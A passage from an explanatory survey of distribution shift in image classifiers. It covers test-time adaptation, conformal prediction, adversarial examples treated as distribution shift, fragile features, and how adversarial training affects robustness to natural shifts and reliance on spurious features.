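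The methods did best on artificial corruptions, the main test in earlier papers. They did worst on the last three datasets, which test for subpopulation shift by including only a group on which models tend to fail. Yu and colleagues suggest that spurious features are responsible. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence. The more a network relies on this association, the more confident and less accurate it will be on blond men, which can reverse the ranking.

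Each of these three test sets also contains only one class, which could itself cause the methods to fail. Two of the ten methods assume that class proportions barely change, and their correlations on these datasets were between −0.79 and −0.96. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues tested five other methods on one class of PACS at a time. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so a single class is not enough to cause the failure. This supports the view that spurious features contribute to the failure, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because PACS differs from the three datasets in many other ways.

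A method can also have a high rank correlation and still give poor estimates of accuracy. If it overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, its rank correlation would be 1. The method would help a team choose between models, but not an ecologist who has one classifier and wants to know how far to trust it. She could instead label 100 randomly chosen photographs from the new site. If the accuracy is around 80%, this would give her an estimate with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, however confident the classifier is.

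### Adapting a classifier to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes the classifier as new inputs arrive. The simplest version updates the normalisation layers that many networks contain. For each feature, these layers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, normally using values stored during training. The adapted network calculates both from the current batch of inputs instead.

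Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a darker camera halves all its values. A photograph that would have given a value of 7 now gives 3.5. With the stored training statistics, its normalised value changes from (7 − 5)/2 = 1 to (3.5 − 5)/2 = −0.75. A batch from the new camera has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adapted layer gives (3.5 − 2.5)/1 = 1, as before.

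This correction assumes that the new batch contains the same mix of content as the training data. Suppose the camera has not changed, and the feature is about 7 for photographs with an animal and about 3 for empty ones. If a herd passes and every photograph in a batch shows an animal, the batch mean is about 7 and the normalised values centre on zero. About half the photographs then fall below zero, where only empty ones used to be. A small batch causes a milder version of this problem, because its mean and standard deviation are imprecise.

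A second version also adjusts some of the network's weights to make its predictions more decisive. It measures indecision by the entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

which is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40%, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and zero for complete certainty. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on a batch of unlabelled inputs and compute the average entropy of its predictions.
2. Adjust a small set of weights, often just the scale and offset in each normalisation layer, to lower that average.
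3. Keep the new weights and move on to the next batch.

If inputs of the same class form a cluster, updating the network to lower the entropy of its predictions tends to move the boundary between classes into the gaps between clusters. This helps when most of the initial predictions are right. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 60% and the right class 40%, lowering the entropy makes it more confident in the wrong class. A long run of updates can end in collapse, where the network gives every input the same label with complete certainty, because such predictions have zero entropy. The updates can also increase the network's reliance on a background cue if that cue makes its predictions confident.

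New classes are another risk, because lowering the entropy pushes the prediction for a fox towards "dog" or "cat". Miyai and colleagues describe a method for CLIP, called UEO, that lowers the entropy only for confident predictions. For the other inputs, it encourages the average prediction to spread over the classes. This protects against unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that the model is less confident about them.

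Adaptation also distorts the accuracy estimates described above. Lowering entropy raises confidence, so more predictions exceed a preset threshold whether or not accuracy has improved. A small labelled sample from the new site is a safer way to check whether adaptation helps.

### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels for each input instead of one answer. The set is meant to contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers take labelled examples that were not used in training and compute s = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the correct label) for each. With 999 examples and a target of 90%, they use the 900th smallest value of s as a threshold t. The set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − t. If t is 0.85, the set contains all labels with a probability of at least 15%.

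If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its s is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below t. This guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, but a poorer classifier produces larger sets.

Under covariate shift, developers must weight the examples by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The threshold becomes the smallest t for which examples with s ≤ t hold at least 90% of the total weight, where the total includes the weight of the new input. This restores the 90% coverage guarantee if P(Y | X) has not changed, the training distribution covers every kind of input that occurs in use, and the weights are known. With estimated weights, coverage can fall below 90%.

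Poor overlap between the training and deployment distributions makes the prediction sets uninformative. Suppose deployment inputs come equally from regions A and B, but only 0.1% of the training distribution lies in B. Inputs from B then have a weight of 500 and inputs from A a weight of about 0.5. A typical collection of 1,000 labelled examples, with one from B, has a total weight of about 1,000, and a new input from B adds another 500. The labelled examples account for only two-thirds of the combined weight, so no threshold based on their scores can reach 90%, and the prediction set for that input has to contain every label.

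The 90% is also an average over inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a rare species if it is higher for common ones. If a photograph shows a species not among the classifier's labels, no set can contain the right answer.

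## How adversarial examples relate to distribution shift

The shifts described so far have causes unrelated to the classifier, such as a new hospital or a change of season. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020), a review of the field, reports that virtually any image an ordinary network classifies correctly can be changed in this way, and that people can barely see the change.

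An attack is an algorithm that searches for these changes. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps that raise the loss. If a step changes the image by more than a set limit, PGD brings the image back within the limit. For small photographs, a common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. Other attacks limit the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

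### An attack as a distribution shift

The adversarial risk of a classifier f is its expected loss when every input undergoes the worst permitted change δ:

R_adv(f) = E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(X + δ), Y)].

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the share of inputs on which some permitted change causes an error. The remaining share is the robust accuracy. Nobody can try every change, so developers run strong attacks and measure the share of inputs the classifier still gets right. This share is an upper bound on the robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

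The same quantity is the worst ordinary risk over a set of distributions:

R_adv(f) = the maximum of R(f, Q) over every Q obtained from P by moving each input at most ε and keeping its label.

The proof in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) moves each input to the permitted neighbour with the highest loss and calls the resulting distribution Q*. Q* is one of the permitted distributions, and its average loss equals the adversarial risk. No other permitted distribution has a higher average loss, because moving an input to a different permitted neighbour cannot produce a greater loss. The adversarial risk is therefore the highest average loss over the permitted distributions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this result for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values, which includes the 0-or-1 loss.

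*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, credits the first proof to Gao and colleagues in 2017 and connects it to adversarial training, in which developers attack each batch of training inputs and then train the classifier on the attacked versions. Adversarial training therefore prepares a classifier for the worst shift within distance ε, much as group DRO prepares it for the worst mixture of the training groups.

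An example with a single feature shows the equivalence between an attack and a distribution shift. Suppose x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and the classifier predicts the sign of x. Its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%. An attacker who can move x by 0.5 always moves it towards the wrong sign, so the means become +0.5 and −0.5, and accuracy falls to Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. A new site where the two classes were harder to tell apart could produce the same distribution without an attacker.

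In this example, some of the moves arguably change the correct answer. An input at 0.2 with the label +1 ends up at −0.3, where −1 was the more likely label in the original data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, raise this objection to Tsipras and colleagues' argument that robustness and accuracy conflict. For images, researchers choose ε small enough that a person would still give the same label. Any guarantee under shift needs an assumption about how P and Q are related, and this choice of ε supplies it.

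### How attacks differ from other shifts

The worst-case distribution Q* depends on the classifier f, whereas ecologists who take a classifier to a new valley will get the same photographs whichever classifier they install. If developers collect inputs from Q* and retrain on them, the new classifier has a different Q*, so adversarial training has to repeat the attack throughout training.

The attacker is also limited to small changes, while natural shifts can move an input much further. Brightening a small photograph by adding 0.1 to each of its 3,072 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. The 8/255 rule allows at most 1.7. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) note in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that guarding against the worst change near each input gives no protection against global shifts.

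*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) makes the role of distance precise. If one can turn P into Q by moving inputs an average distance a, then for any radius r,

R(f, Q) ≤ (adversarial risk at radius r) + a/r,

where R counts errors. At most a share a/r of the inputs can have moved further than r, and the adversarial risk covers the rest. With an average movement of 0.1, a radius of 0.5 and an adversarial risk of 15%, the error under shift is at most 35%. For the brightened photographs, a is 5.5, so the bound says nothing unless the classifier withstands attacks at a radius well above that.

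In an adversarial evaluation, an input counts as misclassified if even one permitted change causes an error. A test on noisy or foggy images measures how often changes chosen without regard to the classifier cause errors. A classifier can therefore have high accuracy on noisy images and a robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) of zero.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Networks tolerate a lot of random noise but fail under much smaller changes chosen by an attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that this should be expected in a space with thousands of dimensions.

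Suppose the boundary between the right class and a wrong one is flat and lies at distance d from an image. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a bell curve with standard deviation σ however large n is. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of the noisy copies, then p = Φ(−d/σ), so

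d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, this gives a distance to the nearest error of d = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times further away than the nearest error, because noise spreads the change over 3,072 directions while an attacker puts all of it into the direction of that error. In three dimensions, the typical length would be only 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than most of the noise.

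Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network was wrong 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further from the test images than the formula predicts.

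When the formula uses the noise errors for only one class, it can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

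For the noisy copies themselves, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If the classifier is wrong on a share p of the copies, with p below one half, then at least half of them lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. No such theorem holds for the original image, because a classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 and still be wrong on 1% of the points beyond. Ford and colleagues found one real network in which the link failed, an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits that withstood small attacks better but did not improve in noise.

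The link between adversarial examples and errors in noise gives developers a way to check defences. Several published defences seemed to work only because they stopped attack algorithms from finding errors that were still there. None of them improved accuracy on noisy inputs, which developers can measure without searching for errors.

### Predictive but fragile features

The noise calculation relates two kinds of error but does not explain why networks make either. One explanation is that the training data contain many faint patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the input.

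Suppose each of 3,072 pixel values independently follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the label. The sign of a single pixel value predicts the label with only 52% accuracy, but the sign of the sum of all the pixel values predicts it with Φ(0.05 × √3,072) = 99.7% accuracy. If an attacker shifts every pixel value by 0.1 towards the wrong label, the two means swap and the sum's accuracy falls to 0.3%.

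Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks on real networks exploit patterns like this sum. They call a feature g useful if the average of y · g(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Features that are useful but not robustly useful are fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the shape of an ear over a fragile pattern that predicts the label equally well.

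They tested the idea by training a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset of such images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

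Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images with tiny adversarial changes, each labelled with the new class the changes targeted. When they chose the new classes at random, the network scored 63.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, they relabelled by a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. A network that had learned the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and get almost nothing right, but theirs scored 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the new class.

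Goh found that traces of robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. These traces cannot explain the second result, because the robust features there pointed to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy both with and without attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. Their account would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned similar fragile features from similar data.

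Fragile features resemble the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which also raise accuracy on a held-out test set. A classifier that relies on backgrounds makes errors when the mix of photographs changes, just as one that relies on fragile features does when an attacker alters them. If the attacked distributions count among the domains considered, fragile features are spurious features.

Fragile patterns do not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran constructed some that teach a new network nothing useful, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile patterns should be called features at all. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose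 representations from them alone.

### The set of images that a network calls "cat"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that the images a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence fill so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to one of them.

To sample the set, they begin with random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient steps until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio,

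(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10. One direction with a variance of 9 and nine with a variance of 1 give 3.6.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues contrast this with about 20 dimensions for natural images of one class, but the 20 comes from a different measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The gap is large by either measure, at about 3,060 against 10 for the participation ratio and at least 500 against 20 for the neighbour measure.

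If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 networks whose robust accuracies ranged from 0% to over 70%. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250. Most samples still looked like noise, but a few from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

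This is a correlation, and adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness without either change causing the other. High dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. A rule that labels an image "bright" when its average pixel value exceeds 0.6 has a full-dimensional "bright" set, yet small changes to an image alter its label only if it is near the threshold. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, although its "frog" set had a participation ratio of 3,016.

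The sampling method may also inflate the estimated dimension. The starting noise varies in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny adjustment, the finished samples are still mostly noise, and their measured dimension will be close to 3,072 whatever the rest of the set looks like. The sampling method itself would then link the measured dimension to the distance from random images, so the agreement between the two predictions would be weaker evidence.

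The 90% confidence threshold is another difficulty. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, so for them the threshold selects an unusually extreme set of inputs. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks that hide their gradients, and sampling failed for one class in each of two other networks.

Their theoretical argument models the set as an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the maximum the 8/255 rule allows. The model therefore accounts for the direction of the effect, but does not by itself explain how an attacker could cause an error within that limit.

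### Are attacked inputs out of distribution?

Attacked inputs are out-of-distribution in the broad sense of the term, but in the narrow sense they are only if P assigns no probability to the region where they lie. Stutz and colleagues studied this with images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated by known amounts. Because they knew how each image was made, they could take any attacked image and find the closest one that the same process could produce. The images this process can produce form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel values.

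Ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it. The closest image on the manifold to an attacked image was nearly always the original, so the attacked image was about as far from the manifold as the attack had moved it. Stutz and colleagues found the same with handwritten characters, although they had to approximate that manifold from neighbouring images.

Such attacked images lie outside the support of P, but so do images with a little random noise added. Random changes, like attacks, are also nearly perpendicular to the manifold. These letter images have 784 pixels, and shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating allow about six directions of movement along the manifold. On average, less than 1% of a random change's squared length lies in those directions.

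Stutz and colleagues also attacked the networks on the manifold by searching for a combination of shift, slant, scale and rotation that caused an error. Such errors existed but were harder to find. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell along with the ordinary test error. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. An error on the manifold is thus an ordinary mistake on a possible input, found by deliberate search. The evidence comes from small, simple images, and the relation was weaker for pictures of clothing, where the approximation to the manifold was poorer.

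Another approach is to test whether a detector can tell attacked images from naturally shifted ones. Attackers can also target ordinary detection scores. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes small changes that make a familiar input look unfamiliar or the reverse. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whole batches of images instead of single ones. They compare each batch with 100 clean images by how widely the network's features are spread and by how those features vary when they add a little noise to each image. They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean batches raise an alarm.

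CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, served as the natural shift. In batches of 50, the spread test flagged 9.75% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and the noise test 7.77%, while both flagged every batch of attacked images. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, both tests still caught over 99% of the attacked ones. The attacks, though too small for people to notice, therefore disturbed the network's features more than the new photographs did. CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, though, and the tests might also flag images from a new hospital or camera.

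The attacker in that comparison did not know about the detector. Zhou and colleagues separately tested attackers who knew about it and tried to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's measurements normal. The table shows the share of attacked batches that each test detected.

| Test | Unaware attacker, 10 images | Aware attacker, 10 images | Aware attacker, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
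| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

A different attack, also designed with knowledge of the detector, evaded detection more often. The combined test caught only 44.8% of its batches of 50 images, and a detector that judges images one at a time caught none of its images. Every image in these batches had been attacked. When an attacker who didn't know about the detector altered only one image in a batch of 50, the combined test raised an alarm 5% of the time, no more often than for clean images.

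## Whether adversarial robustness carries over to natural shifts

Attacks and natural shifts both cause errors that a held-out test misses, so a defence against one might also help with the other. Adversarial training, the main defence against attacks, could raise or lower a classifier's ordinary accuracy at a new hospital or camera site, and the resistance to attack it provides may not carry over. The evidence differs for each possibility.

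### The training loop

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the classifier and correcting it. For each training image x with label y, the algorithm does the following:

1. Attack the image with K steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). In symbols, each step is x′ ← Π(x′ + η · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y))), where x′ starts at x, η is the step size and Π brings back any pixel value that has moved further than the limit ε.
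2. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image x′, keeping the label y.

It then repeats both steps on the next batch, using the updated weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compares ways to fine-tune networks for robustness, uses K = 10 and estimates that this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

A popular variant called TRADES minimises

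ℓ(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the right answer a probability of 90% before the attack and 60% after it. The plain method's loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. With β = 3, the TRADES loss is 0.11 + 3 × 0.23, or about 0.78. A classifier that gave 60% both before and after would have a loss of 0.51 under either method, so TRADES prefers it, although it is less sure of the right answer on the unaltered image.

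### Ordinary accuracy on shifted data

The ImageNet comparison by Taori and colleagues included many adversarially trained networks. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness under attack had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

Adversarial training looked better on video, in a test that scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst among those within ten frames of a chosen one. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average less accurate on the worst frame than ordinarily trained ones, by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. The adversarially trained models lost less accuracy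 between the chosen frame and the worst one, but their accuracy on the chosen frame was lower to begin with. The test is also closer to an attack than most natural shifts are, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same and which one is worst depends on the classifier.

The clearest gain was on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One network that combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from its features was 5.7 points more accurate on these images than its ordinary counterpart, and its effective robustness was 22.7 points. Adversarial training may make networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which would help with drawings, but the noise-removing layers may also have contributed.

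Attacks also break the linear trend between accuracy before and after a shift. In the model that Miller and colleagues used to explain the trend, the classes move in a random direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the direction a classifier has learned. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose the direction. Suppose two linear classifiers are each 90% accurate and have perpendicular directions, and the adversary moves both classes by half a standard deviation directly against the first. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 78%, while the second's stays at 90%. Models with the same ordinary accuracy can therefore differ widely under attack, depending on how they were trained.

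On corrupted images, an adversarially trained network can lose a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than an ordinary network and still be less accurate. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested ViT-B networks at the highest level of corruption. On CIFAR-10, corruption cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 96.3% to 77.0%, a relative loss of 20%, and the adversarially trained network's from 85.0% to 69.6%, a relative loss of 18%. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network was again less accurate on corrupted images, but its relative loss was 32%, compared with 36% for the ordinary network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it did worse by both measures and lost 67% of its accuracy, compared with 57% for the ordinary network.

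Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained classifiers on several domains and tested them on a held-out domain. Half of the training loss came from unaltered images and half from attacked ones. Accuracy on unaltered images from the held-out domain fell from 80.2% to 75.3% on the image styles of PACS and from 44.1% to 27.5% on camera traps. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the drop from 93.6% to 91.4% was within the variation between training runs. TRADES gave lower accuracy than the half-and-half method in four of the five comparisons.

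These results seem to conflict with earlier reports that adversarially trained networks are better starting points for new tasks. But Alhamoud and colleagues point out that developers in those experiments fine-tuned the network on labelled data from the new task. A network may have features that are easy to adapt and still be less accurate in a new domain without adaptation.

### Bird sounds

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training improved accuracy under shift. They trained networks on recordings that usually feature one clearly audible bird and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, where the calls of different species overlap and there is wind and other background noise. Each training set contained only the species in the corresponding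 test set, so new species cannot explain the results.

The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Heinrich and colleagues altered these images during training by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every species, all the recordings that contain it rank above all the others. The average over seven test sites rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples. The second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32 at a noisy site with many overlapping calls. There was almost no gain at the site where ordinary training already scored 0.68.

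The comparison does not show how much the attacks on the input contributed to the improvement, because the method also perturbed the network's weights during training, and ordinary training used neither kind of perturbation. The cause is also harder to identify because Heinrich and colleagues chose the perturbation size using labelled field recordings from an eighth site. This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but a team with labels only for its training recordings could not do it.

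They also tested whether the gains were larger at sites whose recordings differed more from the training data. The rank correlation between gain and shift was 0.43 for attacks that raise the loss and 0.75 for a variant that disrupts the network's internal features. With seven sites, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so both results are suggestive at best.

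The better networks were still easy to attack. On a scale where 1 means an attack does no damage, the score under a loss-raising attack of size 0.01 rose from 0.03 to 0.15 for the network with learned examples. At a size of 0.05, every network scored below 0.01. The perturbations may therefore have worked mainly as data augmentation, by making the networks less sensitive to small differences in microphones and background noise. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest something similar for tissue slides, where differences between hospitals may resemble small changes to pixels.

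### How adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

Adversarial training discourages the use of fragile patterns. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that it can also make classifiers depend more on spurious features, because some of these features are hard to attack.

They start with a linear rule that predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Let σ be the standard deviation of its errors without an attack, and let s be the furthest that an attack of size 1 can move the prediction. An attack of size ε always pushes the prediction further from the right answer, and if all the variables follow bell curves, the average squared error becomes

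σ² + 1.6 · σεs + (εs)²,

where 1.6 stands for 2√(2/π). Adversarial training therefore has a reason to accept a larger σ in exchange for a smaller s.

Suppose the core feature equals the number to be predicted, and a spurious feature almost always equals it too. One rule uses only the core feature, with a weight of 1. Another averages the two, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The value of s depends on how the attacker's limit works:

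- If the limit is on the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), s is 1 for the first rule and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 for the second.
- If the limit is on the sum of the changes (ℓ1), s is 1 for the first rule and 0.5 for the second.
- If the limit is on the largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞), s is 1 for both rules.

With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, using the spurious feature forces the attacker to split a limited perturbation between two features. With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so the spurious feature offers no protection unless its values are larger. If they are three times as large, the averaging rule needs a weight of only 0.17 on it, and s falls to 0.67.

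The averaging rule provides this protection but loses accuracy when the correlation breaks. If the spurious feature becomes unrelated to the core one and both have a variance of 1, its mean squared error is 0.5, while the rule based on the core feature still makes no errors.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two perturbation norms and five attack sizes. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect both object and background, all the networks kept roughly the same share of their ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share than ordinary ones.

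The ObjectNet result is weaker than it looks. ObjectNet's photographs also have unusual viewpoints and rotations, so the background may not be the cause. And even if all the networks' accuracies before and after the shift lie on the same line on the probit scale, networks with lower ordinary accuracy can keep a smaller share of it. With a slope of 1 and an offset of −1, for example, a network that is 76% accurate before the shift keeps 51% of its accuracy, while one that is 60% accurate keeps 38%. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so some of the difference would be expected from that alone.

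Tests that change only the background are more convincing. ImageNet-9 has one set of images with each object on a background from another photograph of the same class, and another set with random backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks trained with an ℓ2 limit lost more accuracy between the two sets than ordinary networks did, compared with only five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ limit. In the most extreme ℓ2 case, a ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary version lost 9.7%.

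Moayeri and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on Waterbirds, training only a new last layer. The accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the other one was wider than for ordinary networks in all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. The evidence for harm is strong for ℓ2 training and mixed for ℓ∞ training, as the theory would suggest.

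A spurious feature can also protect a classifier against attacks. In one experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five classes slightly red and most of those in the other five slightly green, and kept the same pattern in the test set. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain without an attack. This is consistent with the evidence about fragile patterns, because a tint spread over the whole image may be harder to reverse than a faint pattern. So high robust accuracy on familiar data is not evidence that a classifier uses the right features.

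### When perturbations reduce the reliance

Wang and colleagues asked when this harm should occur, using the Gaussian model with one core feature and one spurious feature. Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does, so they used a two-stage version. They fitted the most accurate linear rule to the original data, then shifted every training example against that rule and fitted a second rule to the shifted data. They compared the two rules on a balanced test.

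An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.1 moves both features by 0.1 towards the wrong label. The next table shows three cases of the model under it. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the "match rate" is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training.

| Core centre | Spurious centre | Match rate | Balanced accuracy, original data | Balanced accuracy, perturbed data | Core feature alone |
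|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | ±2 | 95% | 63.0% | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| ±1 | ±2 | 60% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| ±2 | ±1 | 95% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |

The perturbation affects reliance on the spurious feature in two ways. First, it shrinks the smaller centre by a larger proportion. In the first row, the core centre falls from 1 to 0.9, a 10% drop, while the spurious centre, where that feature agrees with the label, falls from 2 to 1.9, a 5% drop. This favours the spurious feature. Second, where the spurious feature conflicts with the label, the perturbation moves it from −2 to −2.1, which makes relying on it more harmful. Conflicts are rare in the first row, so the first effect is larger and reliance on the spurious feature rises. In the second row, 40% of the examples conflict and the second effect is larger. In the third row, the core feature has the larger centre, so both effects favour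 it.

This matches what Wang and colleagues found. ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when the training data had moderate bias, and also under strong bias if the core feature was easier to separate. When the bias was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations did harm. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains from ℓ2 perturbations and attribute the few scattered ones to noise.

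The harmful case most resembles Waterbirds, where the match rate is 95% and the background is easy to recognise. The helpful cases in the table improve accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, partly because the original rule was already close to the core-only rule. Adversarial training therefore does not always do harm in this model, but the results give little reason to use it as a remedy for spurious features.

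The model is also very simple, with linear classifiers, synthetic data and only two features in the experiments. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they ran the usual loop, with a new attack at every step, but only on the same synthetic data. They note that nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are, so a developer could not easily tell which row of the table applies. Because both features have the same standard deviation, the more separable feature is always the one whose centres are further apart. The calculations therefore do not show whether separability itself matters or only the distance that an attacker has to cover.

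### Robust accuracy in a new domain

A classifier can resist attacks on familiar images but not on images from a new domain. Researchers measure this by attacking the shifted test images. Many use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it as the standard for comparing defences because weaker attacks had often made defences look better than they were.

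The table gives results from Alhamoud and colleagues for classifiers trained on a mix of unaltered and attacked images. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 2/255 of the pixel range.

| Dataset | Familiar domains, unaltered | Familiar domains, attacked | New domain, unaltered | New domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (image styles) | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
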